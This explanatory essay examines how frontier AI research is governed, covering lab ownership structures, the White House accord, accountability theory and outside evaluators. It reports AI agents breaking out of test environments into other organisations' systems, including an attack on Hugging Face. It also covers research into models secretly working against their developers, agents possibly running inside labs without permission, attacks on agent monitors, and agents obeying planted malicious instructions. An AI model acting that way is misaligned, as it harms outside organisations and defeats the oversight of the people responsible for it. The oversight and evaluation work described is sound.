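# Governing Frontier AI Research: Expert Bodies, Public Accountability and State Control

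## Who decides about frontier AI research today

Frontier AI research is the work that creates or improves the most capable general-purpose AI systems, including systems that never reach the public. A handful of organisations do most of it. In the United States they are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, and China has several more, among them Alibaba and DeepSeek. People in the field call them frontier labs, though nearly all are companies or parts of companies. Their executives and research staff decide what to train, how to test it and what to do with the result. In the United States, a lab does not need government approval to start training a new system.

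### From training to release

A model is a very large file of numbers used to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. Training sets those numbers. In pretraining, computers run enormous amounts of text and other data through the model and adjust the numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next fragment. In post-training, staff reward the model for useful answers, for solving tasks whose results a computer can check, and for behaving as the company wants. A large run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Executives decide how much computing power to use and research leads choose the data and methods, but nobody can predict exactly which abilities the model will have.

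Companies begin testing a model during training and continue afterwards. Their staff measure how well it can write software, attack computer networks or help with dangerous biology, and check it for deception and disobedience. Companies often also invite outside testers, such as the American non-profit METR or the UK's AI Security Institute, and usually agree with them on what they may see. Each company compares the results with thresholds in a policy that it wrote and can rewrite, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

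Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside its own organisation, whether or not the model is later released. Engineers have the new model write code, run experiments and produce data for training its successor. This use can start before testing is finished, and management alone approves it.

The last step is release, when the company opens the model to customers through an app or a programming interface, or publishes the file of numbers (the "weights") for anyone to download. Once the company has published the weights, it cannot take them back.

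Lawmakers find release the easiest step to regulate, because by then there is a product, a seller and a buyer. The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing and development on a model before its developer puts it on the market, although the developer must then document how it trained the model. Such rules do not address models that escape their test environment, models whose weights are stolen, or models that a company keeps for its own use. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, goes somewhat further. It requires large developers to send the state summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but it does not require them to ask permission.

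In 2026 these earlier steps became a public concern, partly because AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own by operating software) broke into outside computer systems during tests. Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models got into other organisations' systems from evaluation environments, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed testing incidents of their own, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A rule that took effect at release would have come too late to protect the affected organisations.

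AI also began to speed up AI research itself. Researchers use the term recursive self-improvement for AI doing the research that produces more capable AI, which then does more of that research. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, concluded from Anthropic's October 2026 stock-market filing that "closing the loop" in this way is the company's core business plan, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. All of that work happens in internal deployment, so a lab could in principle go through several generations of models before anyone outside saw one.

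### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Much therefore depends on who controls the companies. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, and Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority at Alphabet, which owns Google DeepMind. Anthropic and OpenAI have more unusual arrangements, which their founders designed with the dangers of AI in mind.

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files before such a sale, describes it as a public benefit corporation under Delaware law. Its directors must balance the financial interests of stockholders, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose of responsibly developing advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic has explained that it did not think this legal form was enough,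 because it permits directors to weigh the public interest but does not make them accountable to anyone who represents it.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to fill the gap. It has five seats and holds a single Class T share, which carries no claim on profits but lets the trust elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the four trustees in office that October: Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. AI is not the main field of any of them, and Mowshowitz concluded that the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own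 successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the pseudonymous writer loops (2026).

The trustees exercise their powers through the board. They also advise the company's leaders and, under the original design described in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance), receive advance notice of certain major board actions. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) cites a passage in the filing that explicitly denies them authority over daily management or strategy. The trust may have further powers, since *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, describes it as able to block important decisions. But the company had not disclosed the terms that govern the trust, so outsiders could not tell which decisions those were.

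Even the trust's majority on the board is less secure than it first appears. Press accounts usually give the trust four of the seven seats, but Head Topics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust* reports that the trustees fill only three outright and shareholders fill another three. The trustees nominate someone for the remaining seat, but they need the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove that person, and the founders will probably control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, drawing on Reuters, reports that Anthropic has put its president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. On this account the trustees can be sure of only three votes in seven. Vacancies also affect the majority. In early October 2026, before the share sale, one of the trust's four seats was empty, and under the rules then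 in force the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie.

The founders' power rests on another single share, Class F, held by a company that the seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the vote on nearly everything that goes to shareholders, including the election of directors whom the trust does not choose, and new share issues cannot dilute it. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so neither Dario Amodei nor any other founder controls the 50.1% alone. If they cannot agree, its votes generally follow those of the public's shares. The arrangement begins to wind down once fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days. Libnanews' *Anthropic* describes a further period of 450 days before the company takes the share back. Anthropic told investors that until then, holders of ordinary shares will generally be unable to affect any vote. The company justifies this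 by saying that its founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

This protects the company against shareholders who want a risky model on sale sooner, but much less against the founders. The founders can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders back them, according to *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, an NPR story carried by Head Topics. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that in a dispute over whether to hold a very advanced model back for a few months of extra tests, founders and employees could ally to neutralise the trustees' rights. Mowshowitz read the filing the same way. Each founder's stake was worth more than $20 billion after the listing, and employees together held an estimated $232 billion. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which weakens their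 financial motive but does not remove it.

Under the published terms, the trustees could not order a halt to a training run they believed was dangerous. They could warn the directors and executives, and if that failed, they could replace three directors and hope a fourth would side with them. The new board would then have to instruct management. That might take weeks, and the trustees would first have to learn of the danger from the company they were trying to restrain.

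### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit and later set up a business under it. Since a reorganisation in October 2025, the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has controlled a public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group, in which it initially held about 26% of the equity. The Foundation appoints all the company's directors and can remove them at any time, so it formally has more control than Anthropic's trustees have over Anthropic.

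The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees safety practice across OpenAI. It can require the company to take protective measures, including halting a model's release, even where the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. Kathy Jennings, the attorney general of Delaware, addressed the committee in one of her terms for not opposing OpenAI's reorganisation. When the company's directors deal with safety and security, they must consider only the mission, not stockholders' returns.

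The committee's veto is explicit only for releases. It is open to interpretation whether "mitigation measures" could include stopping a training run or taking an unreleased model away from OpenAI's own engineers. The committee's independence is also open to question, because the Foundation's board and the company's board initially had almost the same members. The exception was the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, who sat only on the Foundation's board but could observe the company's. He told the Associated Press in late 2025 that the committee could ask for a release to be delayed, but declined to say whether it had ever stopped one, because its proceedings are confidential.

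Unlike Anthropic's trustees, OpenAI answers to public officials in one respect. Its Foundation is a charity, and the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities. That authority gave Delaware Attorney General Jennings the leverage to negotiate terms, but neither office exists to judge AI research.

### The White House accord

The federal government's main response to the break-ins kept these company structures and built on them. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump and six executives signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Five of the executives came from companies that train frontier models: Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI), Sundar Pichai (Google) and Mark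 Zuckerberg (Meta). The sixth, Jensen Huang, heads the chip maker Nvidia. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The text fills one page. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quotes most of it, starting from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories promised four layers of control:

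1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep models from hacking into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and sees that someone fixes the faults.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
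4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. According to the text, "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

The accord has better coverage than a rule about release, since the promised controls begin with training. But it has no penalties or means of enforcement if a company breaks its word, and it does not specify who picks the external auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* pointed out. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that it provides no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. A company can therefore hire its own auditor, agree on the standards and have the findings delivered to its own board. Anthropic already lists a safety and risk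 committee of the kind the accord describes. Its two members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and almost a constitution, while House Speaker Mike Johnson called it a statement of principles. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the companies' role as pressing ahead, projecting optimism and policing themselves. Zuckerberg described the accord as a starting point for industry-wide standards, which is probably the fairest reading. Six rival companies signed a list of practices that a careful lab follows, and a legislature could later make those practices mandatory.

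### Four powers

Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but he did not name any members or explain how it would work. Its effect would depend heavily on which powers it received. A body that governs research may hold one or more of four powers.

The mildest power is to examine and report. Inspectors test models, read records and question staff, then tell the public or a government what they found. The lab does not have to act on the findings, though ignoring them may embarrass it. The auditors in the accord have a version of this power, but they report to the company's own board.

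Whoever sets standards decides what counts as an adequate test or a tolerable risk. How much those decisions matter depends on who has to comply. Under the accord, the companies work out standards among themselves, while Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed an industry-funded standards body under government oversight.

A body has the power to forbid if a lab must wait for its permission or stop when told to. OpenAI's safety committee has this power only over OpenAI's own releases. Dario Amodei has argued for a public authority that could block a model from any company.

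Ownership gives the most control over research. An owner can choose the research rather than only reject what a lab proposes, appoint the people who direct it, and close a project without proving that it is dangerous. A government that ran its own laboratory would have all of this power. Anthropic's trustees have a small part of it through their right to elect directors.

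## What makes a body scientifically qualified and publicly accountable

Whether to trust a body with one of these powers depends on what its members know and whom they answer to. An expert body, meaning an institution that picks its members mainly for scientific or technical knowledge, may still be unaccountable, as when a committee of the world's best machine-learning researchers meets in secret and answers to nobody. A parliamentary committee answers to voters but might have no member who can understand a lab's test results.

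### Answering to a forum

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens defines accountability as a relationship between an actor, such as an official or an agency, and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The relationship counts as accountability only if the actor has a duty to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. People often use the word to mean little more than good behaviour, but this narrower definition gives conditions that can be checked.

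The consequences can be informal. Ombudsmen in many countries cannot punish anyone, but they often secure redress because they report to a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. Bad publicity that ends a career also counts as a consequence, as does a forum's veto. If no consequence is possible, the actor is only supplying information.

An expert body on AI would be in two such relationships at once, as the forum when it questioned a lab and as the actor when a legislature or court questioned it. The companies' own arrangements mostly provide the first relationship, but public accountability requires a forum that acts for the public. OpenAI's managers, for example, answer to its Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release. Apart from the attorneys general who supervise the OpenAI Foundation as a charity, hardly anyone outside the company can make the committee explain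 why it approved a model's release.

Accountability is easy to confuse with transparency, participation and control. A lab that publishes a safety report is transparent, but its readers cannot make it answer a follow-up question. Bovens treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, because a forum needs information. He also separates accountability from consultation and participation, which bring in people's views before a decision, whereas an actor gives an account afterwards. Control is different too, since a minister can direct an agency through orders and budgets without asking it to explain anything.

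A body can be representative and independent but have little accountability. A jury is representative because courts draw jurors from the general population, and independent because nobody may tell them how to vote. Yet in most English-speaking countries, jurors give no reasons for a verdict and face no penalty for a wrong one.

Adding overseers does not always improve accountability. Bovens describes a "problem of many hands", in which a decision passes through so many people that the body holding them to account cannot tell who is responsible. The White House accord's internal team, external auditor and board committee could create this problem if each relied on the others to catch a fault.

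### Independence and Tucker's conditions

Calling a body independent means little without saying who is unable to dictate its decisions. A regulator may be independent of the labs but take orders from a president, or the reverse. Independence conflicts with accountability because anyone who can punish a regulator can use the threat of punishment to influence her decisions. A president who can dismiss her for approving a dangerous model can also dismiss her for blocking a profitable one, but if nobody can dismiss her, she keeps her job even if she does it badly.

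US presidents could previously remove members of the Federal Trade Commission only for cause, such as neglect of duty. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, ending a 91-year-old precedent, as Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), the ruling lets presidents remove the heads of most independent agencies at will, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently in a case decided the same day. The leaders of a new AI regulator could probably lose their jobs over a single decision, unless judges saw the regulator as resembling a central bank.

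Paul Tucker, a former deputy governor of the Bank of England, considered in his book *Unelected Power* (2018) when a democracy should shield officials from politicians at all. Voters can throw out a government that fails, he wrote in The Regulatory Review's *Reining in Technocracy to Increase Democratic Legitimacy*, but they cannot vote out unelected governors, and courts cannot cure that defect. Money and Banking's *Making Unelected Power Legitimate* reprints his conditions. After a wide public debate, a legislature should hand a task to an independent agency only if:

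1. it can specify the goal;
2. society's preferences are fairly stable and concern a major social cost;
3. politicians would have trouble committing themselves credibly to the policy;
4. the agency's tools can be expected to work, and experts outside the agency can judge them;
5. the agency will not have to make big choices about values or about who gains and who loses, or shift political power;
6. the legislature can oversee both the agency and the policy;
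7. the office brings enough public esteem that its holders will want to protect their reputations by pursuing the goal.

The need for expertise is not on the list. Tucker does not accept that technical difficulty alone justifies independence, because experts can advise politicians, who then decide. His case rests mainly on the third condition. A government may promise low inflation and mean it, but before an election it will be tempted to cut interest rates. Businesses and workers expect this and raise prices and wages in advance, so the promise fails. The promise becomes believable when officials who never face an election set the rates.

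Governments have a similar problem with frontier AI. A government could promise to stop any lab whose model crosses a danger threshold, then hesitate when the lab is a national champion with a foreign rival close behind. Labs that expect this have less reason to prepare to stop.

Tucker's other conditions fit AI less well. Catastrophic risk is harder to measure than inflation, and nobody can be confident that today's tests will reveal everything a model can do. A decision about which companies may build the most capable systems could also shift a great deal of wealth and political power. By these criteria, a legislature has a much better case for delegating a narrow question, such as whether a model has crossed a threshold the legislature set, than for delegating how fast AI should advance.

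Secrecy makes oversight harder. Money and Banking applied Tucker's conditions to the Federal Reserve and found its work on financial stability harder to assess than its monetary policy, partly because that work depends on confidential information about individual firms. An AI regulator would have the same difficulty with the labs' trade secrets.

Tucker's design rules reconcile independence with accountability by having politicians set an agency's mandate and leave individual decisions to the agency. Members have secure jobs and long, staggered terms, and politicians do not reopen the agency's budget often. No single politician can fill the committee with allies. In return, the legislature sets an objective that it can monitor, and the agency publishes the principles it will follow and the data others need to check its forecasts. Politicians can keep a power to override the agency if the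 law states it explicitly and they use it openly. They can question the agency about a case afterwards, but they cannot privately tell it how to decide one. In the United States, *Slaughter* has removed much of the job security this design depends on.

### How a non-expert can recognise an expert

The politicians who appoint an expert body usually cannot judge the candidates' science. In *Experts* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He defined an expert as someone with a large stock of true beliefs about a field and the skill to answer new questions in it. The novice cannot check those beliefs directly, but can look at the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and at how many other experts agree with each of them.

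Hearing experts argue helps a novice judge between them, but only a little. A novice who cannot follow the details may still notice that one expert has a reply to every objection and the other has none, but a skilled debater can give the same impression.

Counting heads is less reliable than it seems, and Goldman used probability theory to explain why. Suppose an expert, X, believes a hypothesis H. The weight of that evidence is the likelihood ratio:

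P(X believes H, if H is true) ÷ P(X believes H, if H is false)

To take invented figures, if X would believe H 80% of the time when it is true and 20% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 4. A novice who started at even odds should now be 80% confident. Then a second expert, Y, agrees. The novice should multiply the first ratio by another:

P(Y believes H, if X does and H is true) ÷ P(Y believes H, if X does and H is false)

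If Y reached the same view independently and is as accurate as X, Y's agreement multiplies the odds by another factor of 4 and raises confidence to about 94%. Y's agreement adds nothing if Y is just as likely to agree with X when X is wrong as when X is right, for example because Y always repeats X's view.

David Coady replied in *When experts disagree* that this principle is not true in general and that Goldman's proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. Goldman's warning still matters for AI, because many leading researchers trained together and have worked at the same few companies. A hundred signatures from these researchers may carry much less weight than a hundred independent opinions.

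Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports funded by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Staff at frontier labs often own shares in their employers, and the value of those shares may depend on a model's release.

Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Most people cannot calculate when an eclipse will happen, but on the day anyone can see whether the astronomer was right. Some claims about AI can be checked the same way. If a researcher predicts that models will be able to carry out a certain kind of cyberattack within a year, the public can check a year later. Track records don't help with the most important forecasts, because nobody can build up a record of correctly predicting unprecedented catastrophes.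 *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024) is more pessimistic and proposes giving up Goldman's problem altogether.

When politicians appoint members of an expert body, they would do better to ask candidates for their past predictions and a list of their shareholdings than to rely on reputation. They should also recruit from institutions that do not all share the same teachers and funders.

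### Doing the work and being able to discuss it

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish two levels of expertise. People with contributory expertise can do the work of a field, while people with interactional expertise can only discuss it competently with those who do. The idea came partly from the experience of sociologists who, after long study of a group of physicists, could hold an interesting conversation about the physics but could not contribute to the field.

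Neither level of expertise depends on a certificate. After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, radioactive fallout contaminated the hills of Cumbria in north-west England. Another sociologist, Brian Wynne, found that government scientists needed local sheep farmers' knowledge of their animals and of how rainwater behaves on the fells, but were reluctant to listen to them. Collins and Evans count the farmers as contributory experts. They also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism.

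A frontier AI body needs some members or staff who have recently trained or tested large models. Someone with only interactional expertise can question a lab's engineers and follow the answers, but is less likely to notice when the lab has not run an experiment it should have. But most people with current experience work for the labs or have just left them, so the best-informed candidates often have the strongest conflicts of interest. Their knowledge also becomes outdated quickly once they leave.

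Collins and Evans have a third category, referred expertise, for people whose serious research in one field enables them to manage a project in another. Christopher Stubbs, the physicist among Anthropic's trustees, may have some expertise of this kind. It could help him judge whether a research programme is well run, but not whether a particular safety test is sound.

The body needs expertise beyond machine learning. Virologists and laboratory biologists can assess whether a model's advice would really help someone make a pathogen. Computer security specialists can judge whether a lab can protect its model weights from theft and keep its agents inside their test environment. Accident investigators from aviation or nuclear power have seen how organisations come to tolerate warning signs, and auditors know how to get records from an unwilling company. The people who run hospital networks and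 power grids are probably the closest counterparts to the Cumbrian farmers, because they know what happens when those systems fail.

Scientific expertise does not establish how much risk the public should accept, and people disagree about whether it gives experts the right to decide. Britain's regulator of embryo research gives lay members a majority.

### Truman's veto

Americans argued about scientific qualification and public accountability after the Second World War, when Congress was deciding how to fund science in peacetime. Vannevar Bush, the engineer who had organised wartime research, proposed a foundation under a part-time board of distinguished private citizens, who would set its policy and appoint its director. Senator Harley Kilgore, a New Deal Democrat, wanted to tie research to national priorities. He proposed a director who would run the foundation with advice from a board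 that included representatives of labour, industry, agriculture, small business and education. M. Anthony Mills (2026) recounts in *Who Should Decide How to Use Taxpayer Dollars to Fund Scientific Research?* that both sides feared capture, in which a body comes to serve those it oversees, or those who fund or appoint it. Bush worried more about capture by politicians, while Kilgore's allies worried more that scientists would vote money to themselves.

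In 1947 Congress passed a bill close to Bush's plan. With the Senate's consent, the president would appoint 24 part-time members, who had to meet only once a year. They would choose nine from among themselves as an executive committee, which had to meet six times a year and would normally appoint the director.

President Harry Truman refused to sign the National Science Foundation bill. In his memorandum, published by the Truman Library (1947), he objected that it gave control over national policy and large public funds to people who were "essentially private citizens". Two layers of part-time boards would separate him from the foundation's director. Most board members would also work for institutions that could apply for its grants, which would raise suspicions of favouritism however honest the members were. He wanted eminent scientists to give advice and full-time officials, accountable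 to him, to make the decisions.

The proposed members would have been well qualified, but they would also have had the kind of interest that Goldman tells novices to look for. Truman was only partly right about accountability. The board would have had a forum, because Congress could summon its members and cut its money. JSTOR Daily's *Science in War, Science in Peace* quotes Bush's 1947 testimony that the foundation should be fully responsible to the people, "and this means to the Congress". So the quarrel was partly over which branch of government should hold the board to account. But members who met once a year could hardly have explained decisions they had left to a director, an executive committee and dozens of part-time officials.

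Under a compromise that became law in 1950, the president appointed the director and the National Science Board's members, with the Senate's consent, and the board set policy and oversaw the director. James Conant, the president of Harvard, had told Congress that a board was "hard to get at and harder still to push around". His description held for about 75 years, although Congress dropped Senate confirmation for board members in 2011, leaving the choice to the president alone.

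In late April 2026 the White House dismissed all 22 sitting members of the National Science Board by email, though they served staggered six-year terms. It cited a 2021 Supreme Court case about officials who hold significant powers without Senate confirmation. Jeff Powell, a law professor at Duke University, said in NPR's *Scientists see Trump's firing of the National Science Board as an attack* (2026) that if the case did apply, firing the members did not address the problem. The board was due to meet the following week and was finishing a report on the state of American science, according to AP's *Trump administration fires independent board overseeing the National Science Foundation* (2026).

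The members faced consequences, but the White House did not point to any decision it wanted them to justify. In Bovens's terms, this was control without accountability. Mills wants Congress to restore Senate confirmation, which would make it harder for a president to install loyalists. Confirmation alone would not stop a president from emptying the board again.

### Meta's Oversight Board

Meta set up its Oversight Board in 2019, after several crises, to review decisions about what people may post on its platforms. *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* (Yoshino and Lemos, 2026), written by two of the Board's members, reports that the Board has issued more than 200 decisions, which bind Meta to leave a post up or take it down. It has also made more than 300 recommendations, and by the Board's own count Meta has adopted about 75% of them in whole or in part.

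In July 2026 Yoshino and Lemos urged frontier AI companies to create similar bodies. They want each body to have funding that the company cannot take back, and members from around the world who serve fixed, staggered terms and can be removed only for cause. The body should control its own membership, publish its decisions with reasons, and state which are binding and which are advisory. The company should respond publicly to both kinds. Yoshino and Lemos criticise Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust on several of these points, including its one-year terms and its unpublished governing agreement.

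The Board does fairly well as an accountability forum for Meta, but within a narrow range. Meta must comply with its rulings on individual posts, but the Board can only make recommendations on broader policy. If an AI company copied this division, its overseers could only make recommendations on the most important decisions, such as whether to train a model or use it for internal research. The Board's job is also easier because its members can usually read the disputed post themselves, while overseers of a lab would depend on the company for access to unreleased models. Meta can also restore a post it wrongly removed, but a lab cannot recall weights it has published.

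The Board is much less accountable as an actor. Yoshino and Lemos write that publishing decisions ensures accountability to the public, but in Bovens's terms publication provides transparency rather than accountability. Readers can criticise a ruling, yet no parliament or public agency oversees the Board itself or can replace its members. Some of the proposals would widen this gap, because a body that chooses its own members and has money nobody can withdraw is protected from the public as well as from the company. That may be acceptable for decisions about individual posts, but it is much harder to justify for decisions that could expose millions of people to danger.

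### A checklist

Readers can answer most of these questions from an institution's published rules, and an institution that keeps its rules secret fails one of them for that reason alone.

- Appointment: do at least two separate institutions share the choice of members, and do they recruit from several fields? Sitting members should not pick their own successors.
- Removal: can someone outside the body remove a member for misconduct or neglect, after a hearing and with stated reasons? Nobody should be able to do so over one unwelcome decision.
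- Funding: is the money secure for several years, from a source that neither the labs nor a single politician can cut in retaliation?
- Access: can the body's staff examine unreleased models, training records and internal deployment, and interview employees, without the lab choosing what they see?
- Powers: which decisions bind a lab and which are advice, and do the binding ones begin at training, at internal use or only at release?
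- Publication: does the body publish its reasons, its dissents and its members' financial interests? Where it must keep a secret, some elected representatives should see the full version.
- Appeal: can a court or a separate panel review a decision, and who may ask? If only a lab can appeal, the panel will hear about wrongful refusals and never about wrongful approvals.

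## Bodies that examine and report but cannot give orders

A body that can only examine and report may influence a lab in two ways. It can tell the lab's staff about a problem they did not know of, such as a way to break a safeguard, and they may choose to fix it. It can also inform people who have some power over the lab, such as customers, investors and legislators. How well either works depends on what the body is allowed to see and publish.

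### Government testing institutes

The British government founded the AI Security Institute in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and runs it within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Many of its researchers came from AI labs and universities. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. Neither body is a regulator. Their staff test models for dangerous abilities and try to defeat the safeguards against misuse.

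The institutes need a company's consent to test its unreleased models. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements for such testing, according to its *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). That year CAISI's testers found two previously unknown security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on its user's behalf. An attacker who exploited them could have taken over a user's session about half the time. CAISI reported the flaws to OpenAI, which fixed them within one business day.

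CAISI can test a model without the developer's consent if the developer has published the model's weights. In September 2025 it released an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents built on one of them were on average 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions planted in their tasks as those built on leading American models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, used the results to warn against relying on foreign AI. The finding may well be right, but CAISI would probably find it harder to publish an equally unflattering one about an American company, because it works for the Commerce Department, which promotes American industry.

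President Trump's executive order of June 2026 set out new arrangements for federal testing. A president can rewrite an executive order without Congress's approval, so these arrangements are less secure than they would be in a statute.

The British institute is also weak because the models it most needs to see belong to American companies. For part of 2026 the US government blocked its early access to them, lifting the block only in October. The institute cannot examine a new model from these companies before release unless both the company and the US government allow it.

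### Evaluators inside the labs

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing, employee-like access to a frontier lab. A tester who receives a finished model for a few weeks can measure what it does, but an embedded evaluator can also examine how staff trained it and whether they followed the company's rules.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to admitting such evaluators and called on governments to require its competitors to do the same. He wanted the evaluators to check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess its training methods. He cited the precedent of banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a matching promise of "employee-like access" on the same day, 12 September 2026.

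The companies and the evaluators then argued about publication. Amodei had said that evaluators should be free to publish their key findings without editorial control, and OpenAI had endorsed editorial independence. Yet both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, according to sources cited in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters story in The Indian Express. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals, and one proposal would have lab employees watch them work. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve the full text of reports, while Anthropic said the description did not fit all of its discussions. More than 200 researchers, including AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed a letter in which evaluators demanded control of their own findings, broad access and protection from retaliation.

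Anthropic announced its terms with METR on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees received company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or model architecture (a model's internal design). Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, but it can require narrow redactions. METR may dispute these in public without revealing the withheld information.

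Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the claims about chemical and biological weapons in the company's August risk report, and needs approval to publish.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and each has a narrower job:

- Apollo Research has a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether training encouraged models to work secretly against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI could detect it.
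- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards a model for success. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire studies the inner workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them.

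This is well short of what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four can read the company's internal Slack messages and only two seem able to talk to employees. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though it may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

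In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi points out that none of the four organisations is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had put that task first among an embedded evaluator's duties, and its absence matters more than the missing Slack account.

Even short visits can be useful. In early 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and staff from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, later did the same at OpenAI. METR reports that both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities.

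An evaluator that hopes to be invited back has a reason not to offend the companies it examines. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of whether AI agents could start running inside a lab without human permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not make such an operation very hard to stop. The companies had no right to approve the report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before agreeing to release its own information. METR admits that the need for good relations affected its judgement. It set a high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant.

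METR's investigation of the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, shows the same pressure. OpenAI's agents had attacked the company in July 2026. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but acknowledged that they had kept in mind the risk of discouraging labs from inviting investigators after the next serious incident.

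### How fast Anthropic's research is accelerating

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, separately from the embedded programme. It had unusually deep access. It saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and training efficiency, internal surveys and records of how much Anthropic's staff used AI agents. It also held about 15 interviews, which excluded the most sensitive topics.

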